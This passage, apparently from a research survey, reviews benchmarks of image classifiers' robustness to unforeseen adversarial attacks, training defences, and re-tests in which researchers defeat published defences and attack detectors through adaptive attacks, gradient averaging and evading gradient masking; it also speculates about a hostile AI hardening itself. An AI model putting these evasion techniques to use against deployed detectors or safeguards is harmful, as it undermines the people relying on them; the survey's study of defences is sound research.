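| L∞, 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 600 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| L2, 1200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, 2400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, 4800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Robustness therefore partly carries over to other attacks. L2 training improved the scores for every family except fog. The families that improved included warping, snow and Gabor noise, which look nothing like the changes used in training. But the best score for each family was above 80, and often above 90, so a network that had not been trained on an attack remained far behind one that had.

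Stronger training against a known attack can also reduce robustness to other attacks. As the team raised the size of the L∞ changes used in training from 4 to 32, the score on L∞ rose from 72.1 to 88.1, while the mean score on the six other families fell from 42.3 to 31.8. A developer who tested only against L∞ changes, as was usual then, would have seen only the improvement.

Transfer is also stronger in one direction than the other. Strong L2 training scored 80 on L∞ changes, but strong L∞ training scored only 42 on L2 changes. Training on large warps, though not the largest, scored 91 on warping and 31 on L∞ changes. L2 training may have the advantage because an L2 attacker can spread its allowed change over the whole picture or concentrate much of it on a few pixels, so the network trains on more varied changes.

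Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs, which fell from 84.7% with the weakest L2 training in the table to 68.3% with the strongest. The last doubling in strength, from 2400 to 4800, lowered this accuracy by 8.5 percentage points and did not improve robustness to unforeseen attacks.

### Eighteen new attacks

Eight families is a small number, and two of them were closely related to the training attacks. *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2023) revised the benchmark and added eighteen new attacks. One overlays wood-grain rings on the picture, another shifts its colours sideways within horizontal bars, and a third, called Kaleidoscope, covers it with coloured polygons. In each case the attacker has white-box access and searches for the most harmful version within a fixed limit. The team checked with human participants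 that people could still recognise the pictures.

Eight attacks count towards the new score, and the other eleven are for tuning defences and for fuller tests. The score is the average accuracy under the eight attacks at medium strength, so it can't be compared with UAR. The images now come from all 1,000 ImageNet categories, which makes the task harder.

| Network | Training | Accuracy on unaltered photographs (%) | Mean accuracy under the eight attacks (%) | Lowest of the eight (%) |
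|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 76.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial, L∞ | 54.5 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial, L2 | 56.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| ViT-base | adversarial, L∞ | 76.8 | 25.8 | 8.1 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | ordinary, on a larger collection | 87.3 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2 | on a huge collection without labels | 86.1 | 27.7 | 14.2 |

The ResNet-50 results followed the 2019 pattern. Adversarial training helped against the attacks, and L2 training helped more than L∞ training, but both reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs. L2 training raised accuracy by an average of 12.3 points across the eight attacks and lowered it by 20 points on unaltered photographs. The L2-trained network's accuracy also varied widely between attacks, from 39.7% under JPEG to only 0.3% under Kaleidoscope.

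DINOv2, one of the newer networks in the table, did best of all the networks tested even though it had no adversarial training. Another, ConvNeXt-V2-large, got nothing right under an L∞ attack but had nearly twice the average of the ResNet-50 trained on L∞ changes. Size also seems to help. Among ConvNeXt-V2 networks, the average rose from 9.8% to 19.1% as the parameter count grew from 29 million to 198 million. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that ordinary progress in computer vision has brought some robustness to unforeseen attacks.

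These results are some evidence that greater general ability makes a system harder to fool with unfamiliar attacks, and a hostile AI would presumably be much more capable than any of these classifiers. It would not need to know the attack in advance or give up accuracy to gain this robustness. But DINOv2 still misclassified nearly three quarters of the attacked photographs, even though the attacks were limited to moderate strength.

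### The average attack and the worst one

A model's lowest accuracy across attacks matters more than its average when an opponent can choose the attack. Dai and colleagues reported both in MultiRobustBench. They tested 16 defended models on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, using nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. Every model did worse than random guessing against the attack it handled worst.

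To score a model $h$, they divided its accuracy under each attack $P$ by $\text{acc}^*(P)$, the accuracy of a small network trained against that very attack. They then took either the average or the minimum of these ratios. The second of these scores is

$$\text{CR}_{\text{worst}}(h)=100\times\min_{P}\frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}$$

The highest average score among the 16 models was 67.76, and the highest minimum score was 3.30. Since $\text{acc}^*$ can't exceed 100%, even the model with the highest minimum had an accuracy of at most 3.3% under the attack where it scored lowest. Random guessing among ten categories is right 10% of the time under any attack.

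The model with the best average had trained on L∞, L2 and L1 changes together, with extra data, and classified 88.9% of unaltered pictures correctly. The models that did best against their worst attack were among the least accurate of the 16 on unaltered pictures, at about 72%. Even a very small improvement against the worst attack therefore seems to reduce ordinary accuracy, although 16 models are too few to establish a rule.

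Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist. Against one type of warping, no model's average ratio exceeded 38.48, and the models that ranked highest overall were not the best. When Dai and colleagues trained a network for longer, its average score rose but its minimum fell. Warping explains the fall, because when they looked at each attack type separately, the minimum had risen for all the others.

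More data and bigger networks didn't fix the problem either. A million extra computer-generated pictures raised the average score to 69.14 but left the minimum about the same. Small ResNets generally scored better than large ones, and the team suggests this is because larger networks fit the attacks seen in training too closely.

This seems to conflict with the results for DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-V2, where larger networks did better. Those networks had no adversarial training, so they were not fitted to any particular attack. If that explains the difference, a more capable system that hardened itself against a short list of attacks could lose part of its natural advantage. The comparison is loose, though, because the two benchmarks used different images, attacks and networks.

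### Predicting one kind of robustness from another

Testing many networks can also show whether progress against a known attack predicts progress against others. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 models, nearly all adversarially trained, in about 60,700 evaluations. Some of the tests changed the pictures, for example by adding blur or using photographs from another collection, while others kept the pictures and changed the attack.

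Two of the six unforeseen attacks used Lp changes, one with a larger limit than in training and one with a different measure of size. The other four were a colour shift, a form of warping, and two attacks limited by a neural network's estimate of how different the altered picture looks to people. On CIFAR10, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points for models trained on L∞ changes and 42 points for those trained on L2 changes. For ImageNet models trained on L∞ changes, it fell by 22 points.

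These averages again combine very different results. A ResNet-18 trained in the standard way against L∞ changes on CIFAR10 had a robust accuracy of 49.4% against the attack used in training. Its accuracy was 45.5% against the two unforeseen L attacks but only 19.1% against the other four. A network trained only on warping had 0.1% accuracy under L∞ changes, consistent with the poor transfer from warping that Kang's team had found four years earlier.

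For each unforeseen attack, Li and colleagues plotted every model's robust accuracy against its accuracy under the known attack and fitted a straight line. R² is the share of the variation that the line explains, from 0 to 1. Between different L attacks, R² was above 0.7 in every setting. A line also fitted the colour shift results well. For CIFAR10 models trained on L∞ changes, however, R² was close to 0 for warping and for one of the perceptual attacks. How well such a model resists L∞ changes is therefore almost no help in predicting whether it resists warping.

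The team then extended the lines to a hypothetical model that resists the known attack perfectly:

$$\text{predicted ceiling}=\text{slope}\times 100+\text{intercept}$$

For example, if a line had a slope of 0.4 and an intercept of 12, every 10 points gained against the known attack would bring 4 points against the unforeseen one, and a perfect score against the known attack would give 52% against the unforeseen one. Across the six unforeseen attacks, the predicted ceilings on CIFAR10 were 52% for L∞ training and 35% for L2 training. On ImageNet, the predicted ceiling for L∞ training was 52%.

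The ceiling is an extrapolation. The best CIFAR10 model had a robust accuracy of 70.7% against the known L∞ attack, so the trend line extends almost 30 points beyond the data, and the results for warping barely show a trend. Some training methods also produce results well above the line. One model ranked 70th by its resistance to L∞ changes had 46.2% accuracy under the unforeseen attacks, while the model ranked first had 35.8%. The ceiling is best read as a forecast of what more of the same training would achieve.

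Making networks bigger improved resistance to both known and unforeseen attacks, but the gain against unforeseen ones was much smaller than the line predicted. A hostile AI that hardened itself only by scaling up today's adversarial training could expect a similarly disappointing gain against unforeseen attacks, if the trend for image classifiers applies to it at all.

### Attacks that have to work in the world

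An attacker can set each pixel of an image to any value, but a malware author has less freedom because the altered program must still run and do its harm. A detector typically represents a program as a list of numbers. Finding a small change to those numbers that fools the detector takes little computation, but there may be no working program that matches the changed list. Attacks that keep the program working take much more computation to generate, so defenders would like to train on the unrealistic ones.

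*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compares unrealistic and realistic attacks in text classification, malware classification, and the detection of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Training on unrealistic attacks, which take little compute to generate, protected models against realistic ones only under specific conditions. Transfer is also partial with images, and this paper shows the same pattern in settings where real attackers operate. Such transfer helps a defender who can't reproduce an enemy's exact methods, but it helps less against an attack that nobody has invented yet, because the defender can't check whether the conditions for transfer hold.

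### Limits of the benchmarks

Much of this evidence comes from CIFAR10, a dataset of very small images. MultiRobustBench uses only CIFAR10 because running 180 attacks on each model would take too much computation with larger images. Most of OODRobustBench's published rankings and comparisons of methods also use CIFAR10. Nearly all the systems tested are image classifiers from 2023 or earlier, which give one answer per image. An AI agent takes many steps and can sometimes look again, so attacking it is a different task.

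The test attacks are unforeseen only in the sense that researchers publish a list of them and forbid defenders to train on it. Researchers also favour attacks that are easy to compute. In the revised ImageNet-UA, every attack alters the picture through a fixed formula with adjustable settings, which the attacker tunes using a gradient. Fake eyeglasses, stickers and 3D-printed objects have all fooled classifiers, but Kang and colleagues note that such attacks are difficult even to specify mathematically. A benchmark made of formulas leaves them out, so a good score may overstate how well a network would resist an inventive attacker.

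Worst-case scores are also weak because they depend on how strong the attacks are allowed to be. A large enough warp defeats any network and eventually makes the picture unrecognisable to people. If the list includes a warp under which even a specially trained network gets only 15% right, a model that gets 0.5% right has a ratio of 3.3%. It would have the same ratio if the figures were 60% and 2%, although that result is much more worrying.

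The comparison with random guessing also depends on the number of categories. ImageNet has 1,000, so a random guess is right 0.1% of the time. The L2-trained ResNet-50 beats that even under Kaleidoscope, where its accuracy is 0.3%, and DINOv2 beats it easily under all eight attacks. On CIFAR10, which has 10 categories, an accuracy of 0.3% would be much worse than guessing.

None of these benchmarks lets an attacker study the defence first and then design a new family to defeat it.

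## Training methods meant to cover attacks not seen

Training against one attack family leaves a network weak against many others, so researchers have tried training networks on several attacks together, on a wider set of changes, on randomly altered pictures, and on far more data. They have also updated networks whenever a new attack appeared. Most of these methods raise accuracy under attacks that were missing from training, often from close to zero. These gains are better evidence of protection against an attack nobody has thought of when the test attacks differed greatly from the training attacks, and when some were designed with knowledge of how the method works.

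### Training on several attacks at once

The most direct method is joint training, which Tramèr and Boneh tried in two versions. Both versions run an attack from every family on each training image, so the compute they need grows in proportion to the number of families. The "max" version then trains on the result that gives the largest loss, while the "avg" version trains on all the results.

The max version worked fairly well on CIFAR10. Networks trained separately on each type of change had an accuracy of 71.0% under L∞ changes and 66.2% under L1 changes. A single network could therefore reach at most 66.2% against an attacker who picks the more harmful type for each image. The jointly trained network reached 61.1%.

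Joint training against L∞, L1 and L2 changes failed on handwritten digits. The network seemed to resist all three, but attacks that don't use the gradient cut its accuracy to about 52%. Like the digit network of Mądry's team, it had learned filters that ignore small changes, which left the usual search for L1 and L2 attacks without a gradient to follow. Adversarial training can therefore produce the same false robustness that Athalye and colleagues found.

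Joint training can also miss an easy solution. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR10 photograph leaves black pixels at its edges. A rule could send pictures with such edges to a network trained on rotations and shifts, and all others to a network trained on L∞ changes. Averaged over the two attacks, this pair would do as well as if each network faced only the attack it was trained on, but the jointly trained networks did worse.

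Tramèr and Boneh then attacked the max networks with mixtures of attacks, such as a smaller rotation combined with a smaller L∞ change. This lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on the photographs and from 83.8% to 62.6% on the digits. The networks had trained on both parts of the mixture, so it was hardly a new kind of attack.

Most of the test attacks in Kang and colleagues' benchmark differed in kind from those used in training, and joint training on two kinds of attack barely improved robustness to them. Adding L∞ changes to L2 training raised the mean unforeseen score from 50.7 to 50.9 and doubled the compute. Adding L∞ changes to training on warps was counterproductive, because the resulting networks never resisted warping as well as a network trained on moderate warps alone.

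### Limiting changes by how visible they are

Joint training needs a list of attacks. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the list with a single set that is meant to hold every change too small for people to notice. Because nobody can compute what people notice, they used a learned substitute called LPIPS. A program feeds two pictures to a neural network, collects the activity of all its layers into one long, rescaled list of numbers $\phi(x)$, and measures how far apart the two lists are:

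$$d(x_1,x_2)=\lVert \phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert_2$$

*Perceptual adversarial training* uses the same formula as Mądry's team, except that the allowed set contains every picture within a fixed distance $d$ of the original.

Unlike the L∞ and L2 sizes, the learned distance is similar for changes that look equally small to people, so one moderate limit can cover several families of attack. Laidlaw and colleagues checked it against human judgement by showing online participants pairs of pictures, each for one second, and asking whether the two were the same. Across seven types of attack, the distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who noticed the change, for the best choice of network.

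They tested the method on 100 ImageNet categories with five attacks not used in training: L∞, L2 and JPEG changes, warping, and recolouring. When the attacker could pick the most harmful of the five for each picture, accuracy was 32.5%, compared with 12.3% after L2 training and 0.5% after L∞ training. Much of the advantage over L2 training came from warping, where the new method's accuracy was 51.3% and L2 training's was 22.8%. The new method did slightly worse than L2 training against L2 and JPEG changes. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 72.6%, compared with 89.1% for an undefended network.

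These attacks were more familiar than they look. Nearly every picture vulnerable to L2 changes or warping was also vulnerable to the perceptual attack, so the training set already contained much of what the test used. Dai and colleagues made this point in 2022, and they count an attack as unforeseen only if it goes beyond the set used in training. A conspicuous sticker would go beyond it, and Laidlaw and colleagues exclude such attacks from their threat model.

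Laidlaw's team also attacked their own defence, using a more thorough search than the fast one that was practical in training. Accuracy on the ImageNet categories fell to 2.4%. On CIFAR10, the best perceptually trained network kept 9.8%, even though its training had allowed changes up to twice the perceptual distance used in the test. The attack was therefore probably inside the set the network was trained to resist, and the training search had failed to find the worst changes. Training on a wider set of changes helps only if the search can still find the worst ones in it.

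### Penalising unsteady features

Dai and colleagues' variation regularization puts into practice their bound on how much extra loss a wider set of attacks can cause. It adds a second term to adversarial training:

$$\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\ell(f(x'),y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2\Big]$$

The first term is the worst loss over the known changes $S$. The second is the variation of the features $h$ across $S$, multiplied by a chosen strength $\lambda$. This second term penalizes a network for representing two altered versions of a picture differently, even if it classifies both correctly.

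On CIFAR10, the team measured accuracy against an attacker who could choose among the training attack, larger L∞ and L2 changes, warping and recolouring. For a network trained on L∞ changes, the penalty raised this accuracy from 2.5% to 12.6% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 82.8% to 72.9%. For a network trained on L2 changes, it raised accuracy against the attacker from 0.3% to 11.8% and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 88.5% to 85.2%.

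Larger L∞ and L2 changes are variants of the training attacks. Recolouring is a different kind of attack but a weak test, because letting the attacker use recolouring as well as L∞ changes did not lower the L∞-trained network's accuracy. Warping provides the best evidence. When the attacker could use either L2 changes or warping, the penalty raised the L2-trained network's accuracy from 0.8% to 34.4%.

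The penalty also works with perceptual training. The table combines results from Laidlaw and colleagues and from Dai and colleagues for the same type of network on CIFAR10. In the "worst of four" column, the attacker can choose L∞ changes, L2 changes, warping or recolouring for each picture. The last column uses Laidlaw's strongest perceptual attack.

| Training | Unaltered pictures (%) | Worst of four attacks (%) | Perceptual attack (%) |
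|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 86.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 85.0 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| All four attacks jointly ("max") | 84.0 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| Perceptual, larger limit | 71.6 | 27.8 | 9.8 |
| Perceptual, larger limit, with penalty | 72.5 | 28.8 | 30.8 |
| Perceptual, smaller limit, with penalty | 85.1 | 24.9 | 29.7 |

The jointly trained network did worse against the four attacks it was trained on than the perceptually trained networks in the table, which were trained on none of them. It had almost no resistance to the perceptual attack, which was not used in its training.

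The last column may overstate the penalty's benefit. With the larger limit, a plain L∞ attack left the penalised network with 29.4% accuracy, slightly lower than under the perceptual attack. Without the penalty, the perceptual attack had been far more damaging than the L∞ attack. The penalty may remove perceptual attacks or make them harder for this search to find. Testing an attack designed around the penalty would help show which.

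A wider test gave much lower figures. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) trained CIFAR10 networks on one attack family and let the attacker choose among twelve attacks, including the eight main ones in the revised ImageNet-UA. Variation regularization raised accuracy from 0.1% to 5.4% after L2 training and from 1.3% to 5.1% after L∞ training. A penalty that needs less computation, and compares each picture with a randomly altered copy without using an attack, reached 6.2% and 8.4% respectively. All of these accuracies are below the 10% that a network would score by naming the same category every time.

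### Random changes and more data

Some methods improve robustness without any attacks in training. AugMix blends randomly altered versions of each training picture. In Kang and colleagues' tests, it raised a ResNet-50's mean unforeseen score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly raised accuracy on unaltered photographs, from 94.2% to 95.1%. Adding random noise to small patches of the pictures gave 16.2, and repainting them in other artistic styles gave 14.6. Training a larger network on about a billion images, roughly a thousand times the usual number, raised its score from 13.4 to 19.0.

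These networks were not trained on any of the attack families in the test, so the gains are less likely to come from a test attack resembling a training attack. AugMix raised the score on snow from 11.9 to 24.7 and on warping from 24.9 to 38.8. The score on the JPEG attack stayed at 1.8, and the score on L∞ changes rose only from 2.7 to 6.1.

Random augmentation happens only during training and adds nothing to the finished network that could obstruct the search for attacks, so Kang's 200-step white-box tests are probably fair. AugMix still scored less than half as high as L2 adversarial training.

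### Scale, and pictures that fool people too

If robustness grew steadily with computing power, a sufficiently large training run might solve the problem. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined this for L∞ attacks on CIFAR10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million computer-generated pictures and fitted a formula for the loss. For pictures of perfect quality, it reduces to

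$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. Larger networks shrink the first term and more pictures shrink the second, but neither reduces $E$. The team converted the predicted losses into accuracies and found that robust accuracy should level off near 90%.

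Their best network, trained on 300 million pictures with more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, reached 74%. They estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. This estimate assumes today's methods, and better ones would need fewer operations. The team also matched the previous record with 20% fewer training operations by choosing network and data sizes more carefully.

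People also got only about 90% of these pictures right in a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues. In about a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. For example, one attacked photograph of a horse no longer looked like a horse to the participants. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same problem with large changes to handwritten digits, but here it arises at the limit on the size of changes that CIFAR10 tests normally use. A model could therefore get a perfect score on this test only by giving some answers that people consider wrong.

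Bartoldson's team did not test unforeseen attacks. On Li and colleagues' trend lines, a CIFAR10 network with perfect resistance to L∞ changes would still have only about 52% accuracy under unforeseen attacks. If both extrapolations hold, even an enormous increase in compute would not raise accuracy under those attacks much above half.

Models trained on huge collections of pictures and text show a related weakness. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a category. They sampled it by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network's confidence passed 90%. Then they estimated how many independent directions the samples vary in:

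$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

Each $\lambda_j$ is the variance along one direction. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is 10. The measured $d$ was about 10 for real CIFAR10 photographs of one category and about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for the images that an undefended network accepted. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any picture, so a small change to the picture is enough to reach it.

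The team repeated the measurement with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Photographs of cats usually match the phrase "an image of a cat" with a score of about 0.3, but the search could turn noise into images that scored 0.6 for a chosen phrase. These images varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible directions, compared with about 20 for real photographs. A string of random letters gave nearly the same result as a meaningful phrase.

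Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower values of $d$, though even the most robust network had a much higher value than real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a network can't become robust until its categories are about as narrow as human ones. The comparison probably overstates the gap, because people also recognise cats in drawings and in slightly noisy photographs, and a collection of ordinary photographs includes neither. Since $d$ does not depend on any attack family, training that lowered it might help against unforeseen attacks. However, the team measured robustness only against L∞ changes.

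### Updating the network when an attack appears

A defender who can't cover every attack in advance can try to repair the network quickly. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues set two limits on the loss as their goal. The loss can be fairly high for a short grace period after a new attack appears, but it must then fall below a stricter limit under all known attacks. Their method, *continual robust training*, starts with 100 passes through the training pictures and adds ten more for each new attack.

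Without precautions, training a network on a new attack makes it less robust to earlier ones. A CIFAR10 network trained on L2 attacks had 69.7% accuracy under them, but this fell to 45.5% after further training on warping alone. Training it next on L∞ attacks cut its accuracy under warping from 54.5% to 11.2%. Dai and colleagues reduced this forgetting by penalizing the distance between the network's outputs for an image and for its attacked version. With the penalty, training on warping lowered accuracy under L2 attacks only from 69.8% to 62.2%.

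Mixing old attacks into each update helps too. A network trained with both precautions on L2 changes, warping, L∞ changes and recolouring in turn had 34.9% accuracy when the attacker could choose among the four. Joint training from scratch reached 37.4% but took 61 hours, compared with 27 for the whole sequence and about three for each update. Joint training also gave better results on the two other image collections the team tried.

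An update can also weaken a network against attacks it has not yet been trained on. The network trained with the penalty had no training on L∞ changes, and the update on warping lowered its accuracy under them from 34.0% to 15.4%, despite both precautions. This weakness lasted until the defender learned of L∞ attacks and trained the network on them.

The experiment also made the defender's task easier in other ways. The attacks came in an order set in advance, all four had been known since 2019 or earlier, and the defender could run each one to produce as many training examples as it needed. Nobody studied the updated network to design the next attack, whereas Wang and colleagues did this with the repaired KataGo.

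## Published defences re-tested by attackers who knew the design

For years, researchers have tested published defences for image classifiers with adaptive attacks, which they design after reading each defence's paper and code. In four studies published between 2017 and 2022, they tested 41 defences and found that 39 could be defeated or were weaker than claimed. Nearly all of these failures happened under the kinds of change that the defences were supposed to resist.

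### Detectors that recognised particular attacks

Some defences try to flag attacked pictures rather than classify them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. Six did much worse than believed even when the attacker did not know a detector was present. An attacker who knew the detector's weights could evade all ten. Against that attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures such as handwritten digits.

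One defence added an eleventh category, "adversarial", to a digit classifier and trained it to put attacked images there. It caught 98.5% of new attacks aimed at the original network. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack program on the eleven-category network. The attack succeeded every time, and the changes it made to the images were on average only about 10% larger than those needed to fool the original network.

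Another design placed a separate detector beside the classifier. The attackers combined the two networks into one function that scored "adversarial" highest whenever the detector flagged the input. They then searched for images that this function assigned to an ordinary category, and again succeeded every time. The detectors had learned features specific to a few attacks, which the detectors' designers had mistaken for properties of all adversarial examples.

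### How a gradient can mislead an attacker

The seven defences that Athalye and colleagues defeated in 2018 relied on *gradient masking*, which makes the model's gradient useless to an attacker but leaves the model vulnerable.

A gradient attack changes the pixels in many small steps and computes a new gradient after each one. The gradient gives only the slope at the current image, so the attack works only if that slope is a good guide to the effect of a full step.

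Suppose brightening part of a picture by 0.03 raises the loss steadily from 0 to 1, which is enough to change the answer. The slope is about 33, and a gradient-based attack can follow it upward. The defender then adds a layer that rounds brightness to the nearest 0.001, which turns the slope into a staircase of about 30 flat steps. The gradient on each step is zero, so the attack stays where it started. Brightening the picture by 0.03 still fools the network, though, and an attacker who compares the loss at two points 0.01 apart finds a difference of about a third and can climb as before.

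One defence masked the gradient on purpose. Each layer of the network keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the picture can change which values are kept and make the output jump. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR10. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reduced this to 0.16% with an attack that found the overall slope at each step by averaging over 20,000 random changes around the picture.

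Randomness can mask a gradient too. If a network alters each picture at random before classifying it, every gradient belongs to a slightly different network, and successive steps may cancel out. The remedy is to average the gradient over many random draws $r_i$:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\left[L(f_r(x),y)\right]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x),y)$$

Here $f_r$ is the network with the random choices $r$. One defence randomly resized and padded images, and its inventors had dismissed an attack over many such choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

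The third cause they describe is that some defences pass a picture through a long chain of calculations, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control as it is computed backwards through the chain. The attackers got round this with an approximate gradient, as they had with clean-up steps that have no gradient.

Masking can also undermine adversarial training. One defence converted each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, then trained the network on attacks against the converted pictures. Its inventors reported 80% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the conversion. The attack used in training had been too weak, so training had left out the most damaging changes.

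There are ways to tell that an attack is failing. If the attacker may change every pixel by any amount, accuracy should fall to zero, because the attacker can erase the picture. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which applies adversarial attacks to voting, found a network that kept 16% accuracy under one such attack, a sign that the attack was failing. Another sign is that an attack without access to the gradient does better than one with it.

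The inventors of a defence that combined many networks misread a warning sign in their own results. They published a graph in which accuracy was still nearly 40% at an L∞ limit of 0.5, where the attacker can turn any picture grey, and cited it as evidence against masking. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to an unstable series of exponentials and logarithms in the code. After they removed it and strengthened the attack, accuracy at a normal limit was under 5%, compared with a reported 57%.

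### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included some adaptive attack, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to see whether this change had produced better defences. They circumvented all thirteen using only well-known techniques.

Some of the original tests stopped too early. One team trained several networks to differ in their predictions and reported 48% accuracy under a ten-step attack. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%, and running 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a different search method reduced it to zero.

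Other teams had tested their defences with attacks that had the wrong goal. One defence used a separate detector for each category, and Tramèr and colleagues had expected it to hold. Its inventors' attack tried to fool the detectors for every incorrect category at once, although fooling one is enough. An attack aimed at one category at a time lowered accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% in another. Both breaks were partial, and the second version kept a good deal of its robustness.

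A better comparison is often with the same network without the defence. One method mixed each picture with randomly chosen others before classifying it. Its inventors reported about 57% accuracy under their adaptive attack, but accuracy was 43.9% in the re-test. The underlying network had been adversarially trained and reached 42.5% without the mixing, so nearly all the remaining robustness came from adversarial training.

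No single attack would have defeated all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand for each one, although researchers have since begun to give this work to AI agents.

### Standard tests

Researchers who test their own defences can easily write weak attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a ready-made suite of four attacks with fixed settings. Two follow the gradients of different measures of error and adjust their step sizes automatically. A third looks for the smallest change that fools the network, and the fourth does not use gradients. Each attack runs only on images where the earlier ones failed. Using different kinds of attack helps because some classifiers withstand one almost completely but fail against another.

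*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used AutoAttack to build a public ranking of defended models. For almost all of them, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported. The ranking excludes networks with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop that runs during inference, because standard attacks often fail on such designs for reasons other than robustness. It also flags results that look unreliable and invites outsiders to submit stronger attacks. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench is still the most widely used benchmark of its kind.

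### Defences that adapt while in use

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine defences that adjust to each input, and found that all nine were less robust than their inventors had claimed. Some repeatedly altered the picture to remove an attack before classifying it, and others changed the network's parameters or internal activity. A network that adjusts itself in this way might seem harder to attack than one with fixed weights, and it is also closer to what a hostile AI might do.

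Five of the defences started from a network that was already robust. Adaptation made four of these networks worse, by 1 to 5.5 percentage points, and made no difference to the fifth. The other four defences started from networks with little or no robustness, and three of them ended below 13%. The best reached 33.7%, which is well above zero but less than half the reported 69.7%. It took 176 times as much computation to classify a picture.

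In one of these cases, a standard attack suite, AutoAttack, overstated a defence's robustness. The inventors ran AutoAttack on the underlying network and then tested the adapted network on the resulting pictures. AutoAttack returns the original picture when it fails, and the underlying network was robust, so most of the pictures were unaltered. In the re-test, the adapted network's accuracy was 60.9% under this procedure and 52.2% under a more suitable attack, slightly below the underlying network's 53.9%.

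Nine attempts cannot show that adapting during use never helps, and Croce and colleagues still consider it a promising idea.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

Two years later, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, reported an accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR10 and 48% on CIFAR100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. The CIFAR10 result was comparable with the three best models, and the CIFAR100 result beat the best model by about 5 points. They had used no adversarial training, which suggested a new way to make models robust with much less compute.

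The network receives each picture at four resolutions at once, with random noise and small random shifts. The defence takes predictions from many of the network's layers, because an attack that changes the final answer for a picture of a dog to "car" often leaves the middle layers still responding to a dog. To combine the predictions, it rescales the scores and uses, for example, the third-highest score for each category instead of the average, so that one badly fooled layer can't decide the answer.

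Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence with AutoAttack. They also showed that when a program altered a picture to make the network classify it as some category, the changes often looked like that category to people. Adversarially trained networks often have this property, which made the claim of robustness more believable. But the defence relied on randomness, one of the features that RobustBench excludes because AutoAttack may not test it properly.

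Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its inventors' public code. They plotted the loss around a picture and found sharp spikes, which mostly disappeared when they kept the random choices fixed. They then tested the original attack on a deliberately vulnerable version of the network, whose last layer they had retrained so that every picture had a nearby neighbour that the network classified differently. A sound attack should always find such a neighbour, but this one succeeded only 60% of the time.

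To build a better attack, they ran more steps and averaged the gradient over the random choices. They also searched for adversarial pictures on a copy of the network that averaged the layers' predictions, then tried those pictures on the real defence. Each row of the table except the last adds to the attack in the row above, starting from the long gradient search.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR10 (%) | Accuracy on CIFAR100 (%) |
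|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
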